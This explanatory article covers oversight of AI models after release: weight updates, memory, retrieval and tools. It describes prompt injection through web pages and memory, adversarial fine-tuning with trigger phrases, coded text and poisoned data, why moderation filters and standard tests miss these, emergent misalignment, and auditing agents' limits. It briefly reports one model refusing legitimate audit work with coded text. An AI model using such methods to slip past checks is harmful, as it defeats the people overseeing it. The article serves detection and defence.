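# How to oversee changes to AI models after release: weight updates, memory, retrieval and tools

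## The ways a released model can change

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around one or more of these models. A model's output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text it receives. Both can change after release. A company may train the model further. The surrounding software may store notes about a user, look up documents that someone has since edited, or gain a new program to call. Whoever oversees these changes needs to know that they happened and what they do, and be able to stop or undo them.

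### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over a hundred independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train a model on it for weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model with example answers or rewards, alternating this with tests until the model meets their specification. Next they combine the model with other components, such as a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful content. They deploy the resulting system, then monitor and update it. In the report's terms, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built from several models and other components.

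Before deployment, developers normally freeze a model, which means they stop changing its weights and save a copy called a checkpoint. Evaluators test the checkpoint, and the developer publishes some of the results before releasing the model. Updates after release can then undo the freeze, since the usual ways of keeping a model up to date include further fine-tuning and connections to outside databases.

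Companies differ in whether a model's name always refers to the same weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model's identifier never change and that an updated version gets a new identifier. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, and updates to these occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has served several successive versions of its model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, as Abraham and Bucknall point out in *Silent Updates* (2026). They define a "silent update" as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not disclose. This includes an unannounced change to a safety classifier, even if the weights stay the same. None of the nine model providers they examined published enough for an outsider to confirm that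 the model on offer was the one described in its safety documents.

### Weights and context

A short formula keeps the kinds of change apart:

p(y | c; W)

This is the probability that a model produces the output y, given the context c, when its weights are W. The model builds y out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on everything before it:

p(y | c; W) = p(y₁ | c; W) × p(y₂ | c, y₁; W) × p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂; W) × …

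Most systems draw each token partly at random, so the same context and weights can yield different answers. "Behaviour" therefore refers to the whole spread of likely answers across all the contexts the model might receive, and a single reply is one sample from that spread.

The context is all the text the model receives for one response:

c = (instructions, memories, retrieved passages, tool descriptions, user's message)

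The instructions come from the product's developer. Software fetches the memories and passages, and the tool descriptions specify which outside programs the model can call and how. The software joins all of this into one long sequence of tokens before the model processes it.

Further training replaces W with W′, while editing a document, storing a memory or installing a tool leaves W unchanged and replaces c with c′. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, noting that rewriting a model's instructions changes its behaviour without modifying the weights. New weights are used to compute every answer for everyone who uses them, including answers on subjects unrelated to the new training. A changed document affects only answers whose context contains a passage from it, and a memory that the software never loads has no effect.

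The formula also shows what an evaluation measures. Suppose testers pick contexts from some collection D and give each answer a score s(c, y), say 1 if the model declines a harmful request and 0 if it complies. The published figure is an estimate of the average

E over c from D, and over y from p(y | c; W), of s(c, y)

which in this example is the refusal rate. It belongs to that W and that D. Change the weights, or put the model to work in contexts full of memories and tool descriptions that D never contained, and the figure describes a neighbouring system. It may still be decent evidence about the new one. But even with nothing changed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds an "evaluation gap" between performance on tests before release and usefulness or risk in practice, and *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) treats the evidence behind a decision as something that decays while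 models retrain and users adapt.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that tools, narrow fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act in many steps) can all add abilities after the developer has finished testing. They object to the common assumption that a model's abilities follow mainly from the computing power and data used to train it. Their example is Big Sleep, an agent that Google DeepMind built by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger. It became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. They acknowledge that most systems built on leading models do not go beyond the most advanced existing abilities, and that ordinary tool use does not change the safety assessment of the underlying model. But it is hard to know in advance which additions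 will matter, and they doubt that developers can anticipate them all.

Information can also move from c to W. *Cortex* (2026) measures the "context gap", the useful effect that a piece of context has on a model's answers and that is lost when the context is removed. Where the gap is positive, a developer can try to train the model to keep the benefit without the text. After such training, deleting the original text no longer removes its influence. Designers often have alternatives to updating the weights. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), which covers models that update their weights during use, lists the natural ones for a personal assistant as a longer context, a searchable memory, or an agent that keeps explicit records. An overseer would usually prefer one of these, because a person can open a record and read it.

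The formula does not cover everything that users experience as the model's behaviour. A router may decide which model answers, and so which W applies. A classifier may block y after the model has produced it. A tool's code runs on another computer, and the tool's publisher can rewrite that code without changing the tool's description in the context.

### Five routes

**Fine-tuning interfaces** let a customer train a provider's model without holding its weights. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads at least ten examples of prompts with the desired answers, OpenAI uses them to update the weights, and the customer receives a separate model identifier. In many such services, the original weights stay frozen and the training produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the provider stores separately. The change affects everyone who uses the customer's application,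 who may be a few colleagues or a million shoppers. It lasts until the customer deletes the model or the provider retires the base model. OpenAI is phasing out this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers can start no new training from January 6, 2027, though their existing models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft and Google offer comparable services. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune it without such an interface, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copy.

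**Continual learning** means repeatedly updating a model's weights from experience gathered while it is in use. The provider makes the updates, but the data comes from users, who may not know that their reactions affect the model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its coding model, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and deploys the new checkpoint if the results are good. The change reaches everyone served by that checkpoint. A checkpoint may be in service for only part of a day, but the next one is trained from it, so a habit the model picks up can last for months after that checkpoint is replaced. Most language models do not yet learn this way. Goemans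 and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks damages performance on old ones.

**Retrieval stores** are collections of documents that software searches for passages to copy into the model's context. Anyone who can write to the collection can change the model's answers. In a company, that may be any employee with access to the shared drive. If the system searches the open web, it is anyone with a website. The change affects every user whose question retrieves the passage, and it lasts until someone corrects the document and the software refreshes its index.

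Many of these stores search by embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for each passage in advance and for each question as it arrives, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A question about refund deadlines can thus find a passage on "getting your money back within thirty days", even though the two share hardly any words. This method makes oversight harder because a person can't learn anything by looking at the numbers. Also, only a limited number of passages are picked, so adding one document can push another out of the context even though nobody has changed it.

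**Persistent memory** consists of records that a system writes in one session and reads in later ones. The system usually makes these changes itself during ordinary conversations. Gao and colleagues describe Mem0, a memory program that extracts important facts from recent dialogue, then adds them as new records, merges them with existing ones or deletes records that they contradict. A change normally affects only one user, or a team that shares an assistant. It lasts until a person or the software deletes or overwrites the record, which may never happen.

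**Installed tools and skills** extend what a model can do. A tool is outside software that the model can call, along with a description of it. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that the model loads for a type of task. Users can install either one for themselves, and an administrator can often do so for a whole organisation. The installation lasts until someone removes it, but a tool may change in the meantime because its publisher still controls the software. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which concerns AI agents that run computer networks, warns that tool interfaces may change, disappear or acquire new behaviour, sometimes quietly.

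The routes that work through the context share a weakness called prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a sentence asking any AI system that reads it for the user's private files. The model receives the developer's instructions and the page as one sequence of tokens. Only its training inclines it to follow the developer's instructions and treat the page as material to read, and this can fail. If the system then saves the planted instruction as a memory, a single page can influence sessions weeks later.

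### Auditable, reversible, gated

A change is *auditable* if an inspector can establish what changed, when, from what source and with what effect on behaviour. The test is whether a competent stranger can do this with the records and access to the system, but without help from the person who made the change. Good logs and saved copies will supply the first three answers. To find the effect on behaviour, the stranger has to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, running each version several times because its outputs vary randomly.

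Reading a change is different from predicting its effect. Someone with two checkpoints can list every weight that differs and still have little idea what the new model will do. A stored memory such as "The user prefers short answers" is much easier to read, but only trials can show whether it will one day lead the model to leave a warning out of a medical answer. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so trials may become less dependable.

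A change is *reversible* if the system can return to behaving as though the change had never happened. To test this, a tester can record the system's answers to a fixed set of inputs, make the change, undo it, and run the inputs again. The change passes if the new answers differ from the first ones no more than two runs of the unchanged system would differ from each other, though a finite set of inputs can miss lasting effects. Deleting a record is not enough to show that its effects are gone, because the system may have made summaries from it in the meantime. Rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, is more thorough, but it also discards every later change. Undoing a change can also make auditing harder. In the current versions of Anthropic's programming libraries, one command for deleting a skill also removes all its versions, so an inspector who arrives afterwards will need a copy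 from somewhere else.

*Gated* means that a change must pass a check or get approval before it takes effect. One way to test this is to attempt a harmless change without approval and another that should fail the check. If either reaches a user, there is no gate, even if an alert goes out promptly afterwards. The gate can be automatic, like Cursor's tests before each deployment, or it can depend on permissions. Under Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, for example, ordinary users may train a model but only owners may deploy it. Passing this test shows that a gate exists, but how much the gate catches depends on what is checked.

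All of these tests concern the stored change, meaning the altered weights, record, document or installation, and not its consequences. If a false memory leads an assistant to send a confidential file to the wrong address, deleting the memory may fully restore the assistant, but it won't recover the file. Reversing a change also can't undo what someone has already done based on the model's answer. The problem is greater with agents, systems that pursue goals through many actions of their own, because people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm. When a system only drafts text for a person to review, being able to undo a change a week later may be enough protection. Once the system can send files, make payments or delete data, more of the protection has to come before the change takes effect, or between the model's decision and the action.

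## Fine-tuning through a provider's interface

Suppose a shop wants a model that answers customers' emails the way its best employee does. The shop could describe that style in the model's instructions, or it could pay a provider to train a model on the employee's past replies. The steps for training are much the same at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

### One job from start to finish

The shop first puts its examples in a text file, with one conversation per line, each ending in the reply the model should learn to give. OpenAI suggests starting with 50 good examples, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. Once the shop uploads the file, the provider can read every example, but the format has no field for where the examples came from, so only the shop knows whether an employee wrote a reply, another model generated it or somebody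 copied it from a website.

Some providers screen the file before training begins. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, its software looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any of these exceeds a severity threshold, which customers can't change, the job fails, the shop learns which categories caused the failure, and Microsoft charges nothing.

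For the training itself, the shop chooses a base model and a few settings, such as the number of passes through the file. The provider's software then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for N examples is roughly

L(W) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | cᵢ; W)

where yᵢ is the reply in example i and cᵢ is the text before it. The loss falls as the model gives the shop's replies a higher probability. Microsoft shows the customer this figure during training, along with the loss on a second set of examples that the customer has held back, so that the shop can notice if the model is only memorising. Neither figure measures safety. A model could learn to write excellent refund emails and at the same time become more willing to help with a burglary, and the shop would see the same falling curve.

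Customers can stop a job while it runs. OpenAI lets them pause, resume or cancel it, and Google lets them cancel it. When a Microsoft customer pauses a job, the service saves a checkpoint but makes it available for deployment only after safety evaluations, so customers can't avoid the tests by stopping early.

When training ends, the provider tests the finished model. OpenAI scores it in 13 categories, including harassment, advice on illicit acts, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors, and blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any category. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and applies thresholds to the same kinds of content it looked for in the file. Both companies tell the customer which categories failed, which helps customers repair their data but also gives dishonest ones some idea of what to hide. Google's instructions for creating a job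 include an optional evaluation of qualities such as fluency. They list no safety test that a customer must pass, so it is unclear whether Google runs one itself.

Microsoft's service logs only the verdict of these tests, "deployable" or "not deployable". An inspector who wants to know a year later why the model passed won't have its answers to examine, unless the shop ran its own tests and kept the results.

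A model that passes becomes available under a private identifier, which at OpenAI includes the name of the base model. The shop puts this identifier into its email software. Since the base model hasn't changed, the shop can undo the update by switching back to the old identifier, as long as the provider still runs the old model. Microsoft's customers can also turn on automatic deployment, which puts the model from a successful job into service without anyone at the shop trying it first. They can later delete the model and the uploaded files. Deleting the files removes the best evidence of what the model was supposed to learn, and someone could easily do this during a routine clean-up.

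Once customers' emails start arriving, the remaining protection is monitoring. Microsoft can screen prompts and answers in real time for models it hosts, if content filtering is on. OpenAI's main programming interface stores responses for 30 days by default, so the shop can review the past month's answers. A provider's filter may detect a threat or a bomb recipe, but it has no information about the shop's policies, so the shop itself has to check for wrong answers such as a promise of free returns, which it stopped offering in March.

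### Why it isn't enough to screen each example

A content filter reads one example at a time and gives each a verdict. The finished weights, however, depend on all the examples together:

W′ = Train(W; x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A fine-tuning file can teach a model something that no single line contains. For instance, many harmless examples might share an unusual instruction followed by an obliging answer. Together, they can teach the model to obey any request that comes after that instruction. Other files teach the model a code that makes harmful text look like nonsense or ordinary English.

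In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight malicious training files through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged nothing in most of them. The two files with the most flagged examples both contained material from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ordinary questions and answers. The filter flags 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer itself. In one of the two files, 1% of the examples were malicious, and the filter flagged none of them. A provider that rejected files based on these flags would have rejected a harmless dataset and accepted most of the malicious files.

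Testing the finished model has a similar weakness. Many of the eight models looked fairly safe when the researchers asked them a standard set of harmful questions. But they gave harmful answers when the questions took the form used in training, for example with the special instruction added or written in the code the model had learned. A tester who hasn't studied the training file is unlikely to guess the right form.

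In some jobs, the file contains no answers to screen. For reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program or model that scores answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says the platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) advertises that customers need no labelled data. The prompts alone don't determine what such a model will learn, so an inspector has to examine the grader and a sample of the answers it rewarded.

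### Narrow training with broad effects

A customer can damage a model without meaning to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it give misaligned answers, meaning answers that go against the developer's intentions, to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a comparison in which they trained on the same flawed code, presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The two datasets are almost the same word for word, and a filter that examined only the code could not distinguish the one that causes broad misalignment from the one that mostly doesn't.

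The effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Rates like these vary a lot with the questions asked, so they can't be used to predict the results of other fine-tuning jobs.

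Researchers still disagree about why a narrow lesson spreads so far. One explanation is that the model already contains something like a bad character, which the training brings out. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in these activations that four unrelated kinds of bad training data share. These directions exist before any fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the component of the activations along these directions throughout training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. These results are good evidence that the component helps cause the behaviour, at least in the models they used. Spreading a fixed quantity of bad data over more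 subjects also made the broad misalignment worse. A provider that looks for a suspicious amount of bad material on any one subject could miss a training file that spreads it over many.

Changing the training schedule doesn't seem to be an easy way to limit the broad damage from fine-tuning on a narrow task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules and found no strong case of one that taught the task equally well with less damage. They did find that the original model's activations on the test questions could predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. A provider might use this to decide which questions to ask after training, but a closed provider's customers can't, because the interface doesn't show the activations.

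Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. A model might still refuse every request for a weapon yet give deceptive advice about savings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that distinguishes the two. It measures how eight kinds of misaligned behaviour change between the base model and the fine-tuned one, and it pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. It also reports refusals, coherence and general ability, because a model that has only become less competent can look misaligned. By contrast, the provider gates described above apply a fixed threshold to the fine-tuned model, so a model could lose much of its original caution and still pass.

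Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every training example is harmless. Egler and colleagues say that Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, can interfere with a model's safeguards, and they cite work by Guan and colleagues (2025) on harmless but unusual examples that severely damage safety. They saw a mild case themselves when a model they had trained on Kashmiri, a language with little available training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't especially helpful or coherent. One plausible cause is that the model complies in every training example, so it sees no examples of refusal. This is probably the more relevant risk for the shop with its refund emails, and the sensible precaution is to run the same harmful requests through the base model and the new one before deploying the new one.

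### An AI agent as auditor

Egler and colleagues wanted to detect malicious fine-tuning jobs before deployment, including those that pass the ordinary filters. They gave a language model access to the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to investigate as a human auditor might. They assumed that the original model was harmless and looked only for behaviour that the fine-tuning had added.

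For the test they produced thirteen fine-tuned models through OpenAI's own interface, starting from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight were adversarial:

- Two had learned to comply whenever a particular instruction was present.
- Two had learned to exchange harmful text in code.
- One came from a file in which 1% of the examples were malicious.
- One had learned from insecure code and become broadly misaligned.
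- One had learned from insecure code linked to a trigger phrase, so that it misbehaved only when the phrase appeared.
- One had learned from lists of numbers produced by a misaligned model, which can pass on that model's tendencies even though the numbers look meaningless.

The five benign models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, Kashmiri text, and the security-course version of the insecure code. The researchers chose some of these datasets because they expected the resulting models to be hard to confirm as benign.

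The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The researchers preferred it to the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with openly coded text. Sonnet 4 could read training examples one at a time or request a summary of the whole file, which a smaller model prepared in blocks of 100 examples. It could put the same question to the original and fine-tuned models and compare their answers. It could also write and run programs, and run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or adapted by adding an instruction from the training file or translating the requests into a code. It used these tools in any order, then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explained its reasons.

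The researchers ran 20 audits of each model with each combination of tools, for a total of 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones per combination. They then counted a job as malicious if its score exceeded a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more harmless jobs, so the table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates.

| What the auditor could use | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
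|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Training data, questions and summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
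| Training data, questions, adapted benchmark and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and the ability to run programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor detected 56.2% of the adversarial cases when it had all the tools, compared with 23.1% from the training data alone and 19.4% from the standard benchmark alone. It caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. The gain came largely from using evidence from one source to guide the search in another. For example, the auditor could work out a code from a few training examples, ask a harmful question in that code and decode the reply. The model trained on lists of numbers was the hardest to catch because its training file contained almost no clue about what to ask.

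The table's figures are also fragile. With 100 benign audits, a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. Allowing that alarm raises the detection rate with all tools from 6.2% to 56.2%, so a slightly different score on one or two harmless jobs could have changed the headline result greatly. Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with an underlying false positive rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. But the audits were 20 repeats on each of five datasets, so they cover little of the variety of files that customers upload.

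Some false alarms had a reasonable basis. The auditor noticed the Kashmiri model's weaker refusals, and it gave the protein model high scores because it thought the data contained false medical information. A skilled auditor can also push an ordinary model into a harmful answer and then blame the fine-tuning, which Egler and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their set-up.

Repeating the audit improved detection. In another version, ten agents each investigated the same job, and an eleventh read their findings, looked further and gave the final score. Using only the training data and questions to the models, this team detected 49.4% with no false positives in the test, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit with these tools cost about $1 and took several minutes. The average fine-tuning job cost $120, so a provider could probably afford the team as well.

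The auditor is exposed to prompt injection because it reads text that the suspect wrote. A training file could include lines meant to persuade the auditor that everything is fine. The researchers' attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### What the detection rate means at scale

Suppose that a provider receives 10,000 jobs and that 10 of them are malicious. The second number is only an assumption, since nobody outside the providers knows the real share. At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor would wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs. With a detection rate of 56.2%, it would correctly flag 5.6 of the 10 malicious ones, on average. In general, if π is the share of malicious jobs, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

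share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

which here comes to about 5%. Roughly one alarm in nineteen would be real, and more than four malicious jobs would still get through. With the training data alone, the provider would have the same hundred false alarms and catch 2.3 attacks. With the standard benchmark alone, it would catch 1.9.

Automatically rejecting every flagged job would therefore stop about six attackers but unfairly turn away a hundred customers. The auditor still seems quite valuable for choosing which jobs to examine more closely, because it reduces 10,000 jobs to about 106, which a small team could review by hand. A second automated audit with the same rates would leave about one false alarm and three real detections if its mistakes were independent of the first audit's. They probably wouldn't be, since a dataset that looks suspicious once tends to look suspicious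 again. The provider would also have to withhold flagged models until the review was over, because otherwise the audit would raise an alert without preventing anyone from using them.

### OpenAI's wind-down and the services that remain

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service on which Egler and colleagues ran their tests. OpenAI shut out new users on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will accept no jobs from January 6, 2027. A fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on January 14, 2027, so a GPT-4.1 model that a customer trains in the first days of January will run for little more than a week. OpenAI had already scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for removal on October 23,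 2026.

OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its published timeline. There is no good evidence that it was a safety measure, although it removes one way to weaken a model's safeguards.

When a provider retires a base model, its customers face a change they didn't choose. The shop will have to move its email assistant to another model and won't be able to go back to the old one. Its old test results won't apply to the replacement. After January 14, no researcher will be able to repeat the audits on the same thirteen models unless OpenAI agrees to special arrangements for continued access.

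Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft's service includes OpenAI models, and Google Cloud was still offering fine-tuning for its Gemini models in July 2026. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova and Titan models, several of Meta's open-weight Llama models and one model from Anthropic, the old Claude 3 Haiku.

Several services focus on open-weight models or include them. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers training for the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi; the customer writes the training procedure and Together supplies the infrastructure. It is unclear which safety tests, if any, these companies require a customer's open-weight model to pass. AWS's list mentions none, though AWS may still require some, and Microsoft's description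 of its safety evaluation names only OpenAI models. A customer should ask the host which tests apply rather than assume that those for closed models do.

A host could apply such gates, or even run an auditing agent, because it has the training file and both versions of the model. But a customer whose fine-tuning job the host refuses can download the same base model and train it on rented computers, where no provider screens the file or tests the result.

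## Finding and undoing the effects of a weight update

An inspector with a complete list of the weights an update changed still can't work out how the model will behave, because the effect of each change depends on the other weights and on the text the model receives.

A toy model with two weights shows the difficulty. Suppose it turns an input x into the output

b × max(0, a × x − 10)

and that a and b both start at 1. An update then raises a to 2. For any x up to 5, the output is 0 both before and after, so a tester who tries only small inputs will notice nothing. At x = 10, the output rises from 0 to 10. Had b been 0, the same update would have made no difference to any input. An inspector who knows only that a rose by 1 can't tell these cases apart.

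In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model describe its own update. They produced 4,760 small updates to a base model, each teaching it to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, whenever the user's message began with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train an adapter that makes an updated model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the other 100 updates, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for closeness to the real topic, while guesses based on twenty ordinary questions without the code scored 1.38. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news stories that other updates had taught, so an inspector would have to know roughly what kind of change to look for.

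Most inspectors therefore run the models, so they can compare the two checkpoints' answers or internal activations. An outside customer can run statistical tests on a small part of the output.

### Comparing answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, another language model listed the differences between the two answers. Software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". The researchers then checked the hypotheses on 500 fresh prompts, measuring how often the behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often the hypothesis was right about which model showed it.

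One pair consisted of the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. The method found undocumented differences between them, which a manual check confirmed. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. In another pair, one model had been trained on risky financial advice. Using the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice identified the right model every time, but the behaviour appeared in only 3.4% of the test prompts (17 out of 500). The method also found that this model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the other model.

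The comparison failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume, without mentioning it, that the user was a woman. It turned up shorter answers and factual errors, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption itself. Few of the prompts gave the model a chance to reveal the assumption, and it rarely did so even on those. An auditing agent like the one Egler and colleagues built has the training file, so it can choose better questions than an inspector who has only the two models.

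Any comparison of this kind can miss rare behaviours. If an update affects one prompt in a thousand, a random set of a thousand prompts has about a 37% chance of containing no affected prompts.

### Comparing activations

An inspector who has both sets of weights can also look for changes that the answers don't reveal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had each learned something narrow, such as false facts about baking, bad medical advice or a word-guessing game. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the training and looked at the first five tokens of each sample. For each of the five positions they computed

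δ = average of (h′ − h)

where h and h′ are the activations halfway through the original and the fine-tuned model. Effects that depend on the particular sample should largely cancel out in the average, leaving what the fine-tuning added to every text.

The researchers made δ readable in two ways. First, they converted it into the words it most resembled, which included "culinary" for a model trained on cake recipes. Second, they added an enlarged copy of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing. When they asked the model trained on cake recipes for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write a baking method.

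An AI agent that received these activation results and could ask both models five questions identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in only 39%, even with fifty questions. The first agent also recognised, without asking any questions, that one model had learned a fondness for cats from lists of numbers. Egler and colleagues' auditor had the most trouble with this kind of training file.

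These traces are probably a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by favouring cakes whatever the input. To test this, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. This worsened performance on the fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models they tried, improved it on ordinary text.

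The method works much less well on broader updates. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Adding one piece of unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and when there was as much unrelated text as training examples, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. A provider's regular updates to its main model are usually broad, so failing to find readable traces of them is weak evidence that little has changed.

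Subtracting activations also requires two models with the same internal layout. A provider that replaces a model with one of a different design could use a crosscoder, a program that learns a shared dictionary of internal features for both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder to look for features, such as biases or capabilities, that distinguish the two models.

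### Detecting a change from outside

Customers of a closed model can't examine its activations, and the provider may already have withdrawn the old version. Testing the model may also break the contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. A customer who has saved some of the model's earlier output can still find out cheaply whether something has changed.

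Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They also ask for log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the likeliest next tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next even if nobody has touched the model, partly because the server processes each request alongside other people's. The test therefore compares averages from two periods:

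S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. To test whether S is unusually large, the software shuffles the samples between the two periods many times and recalculates S each time. If very few shuffles give an S as high as the original, chance is a poor explanation for the original value.

In laboratory trials, the test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Adapters, which change the weights far less, were harder to detect. The researchers then monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, using a stricter alarm rule, and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply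 and two wouldn't give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without the providers' records, outsiders can't be sure how many of the 37 alarms were correct.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* instead uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the response. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing a token, to zero. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time, but for a border input the first token varies. Almost any small change to the weights breaks the tie. The researchers proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to small changes grows without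 limit for a tied prompt and vanishes for an untied one.

The researchers look for border inputs by trying very short prompts three times each, then take 50 reference samples from each one they choose. Later checks take three samples from each of five prompts. If two tokens tie exactly, the three samples from one prompt will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand. In a 23-day trial on 53 services, the method found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had started redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different model. The method can't be used everywhere, since more than a fifth of the 131 services searched had no border inputs that the researchers could find.

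Neither test can distinguish new weights from new hardware, or a harmful update from a harmless one. Both use only the start of the answer, so they could miss a change that only makes answers end sooner. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and treat them differently from other prompts. The tests are most useful as a cheap way for a customer to decide when to pay for a proper comparison of answers.

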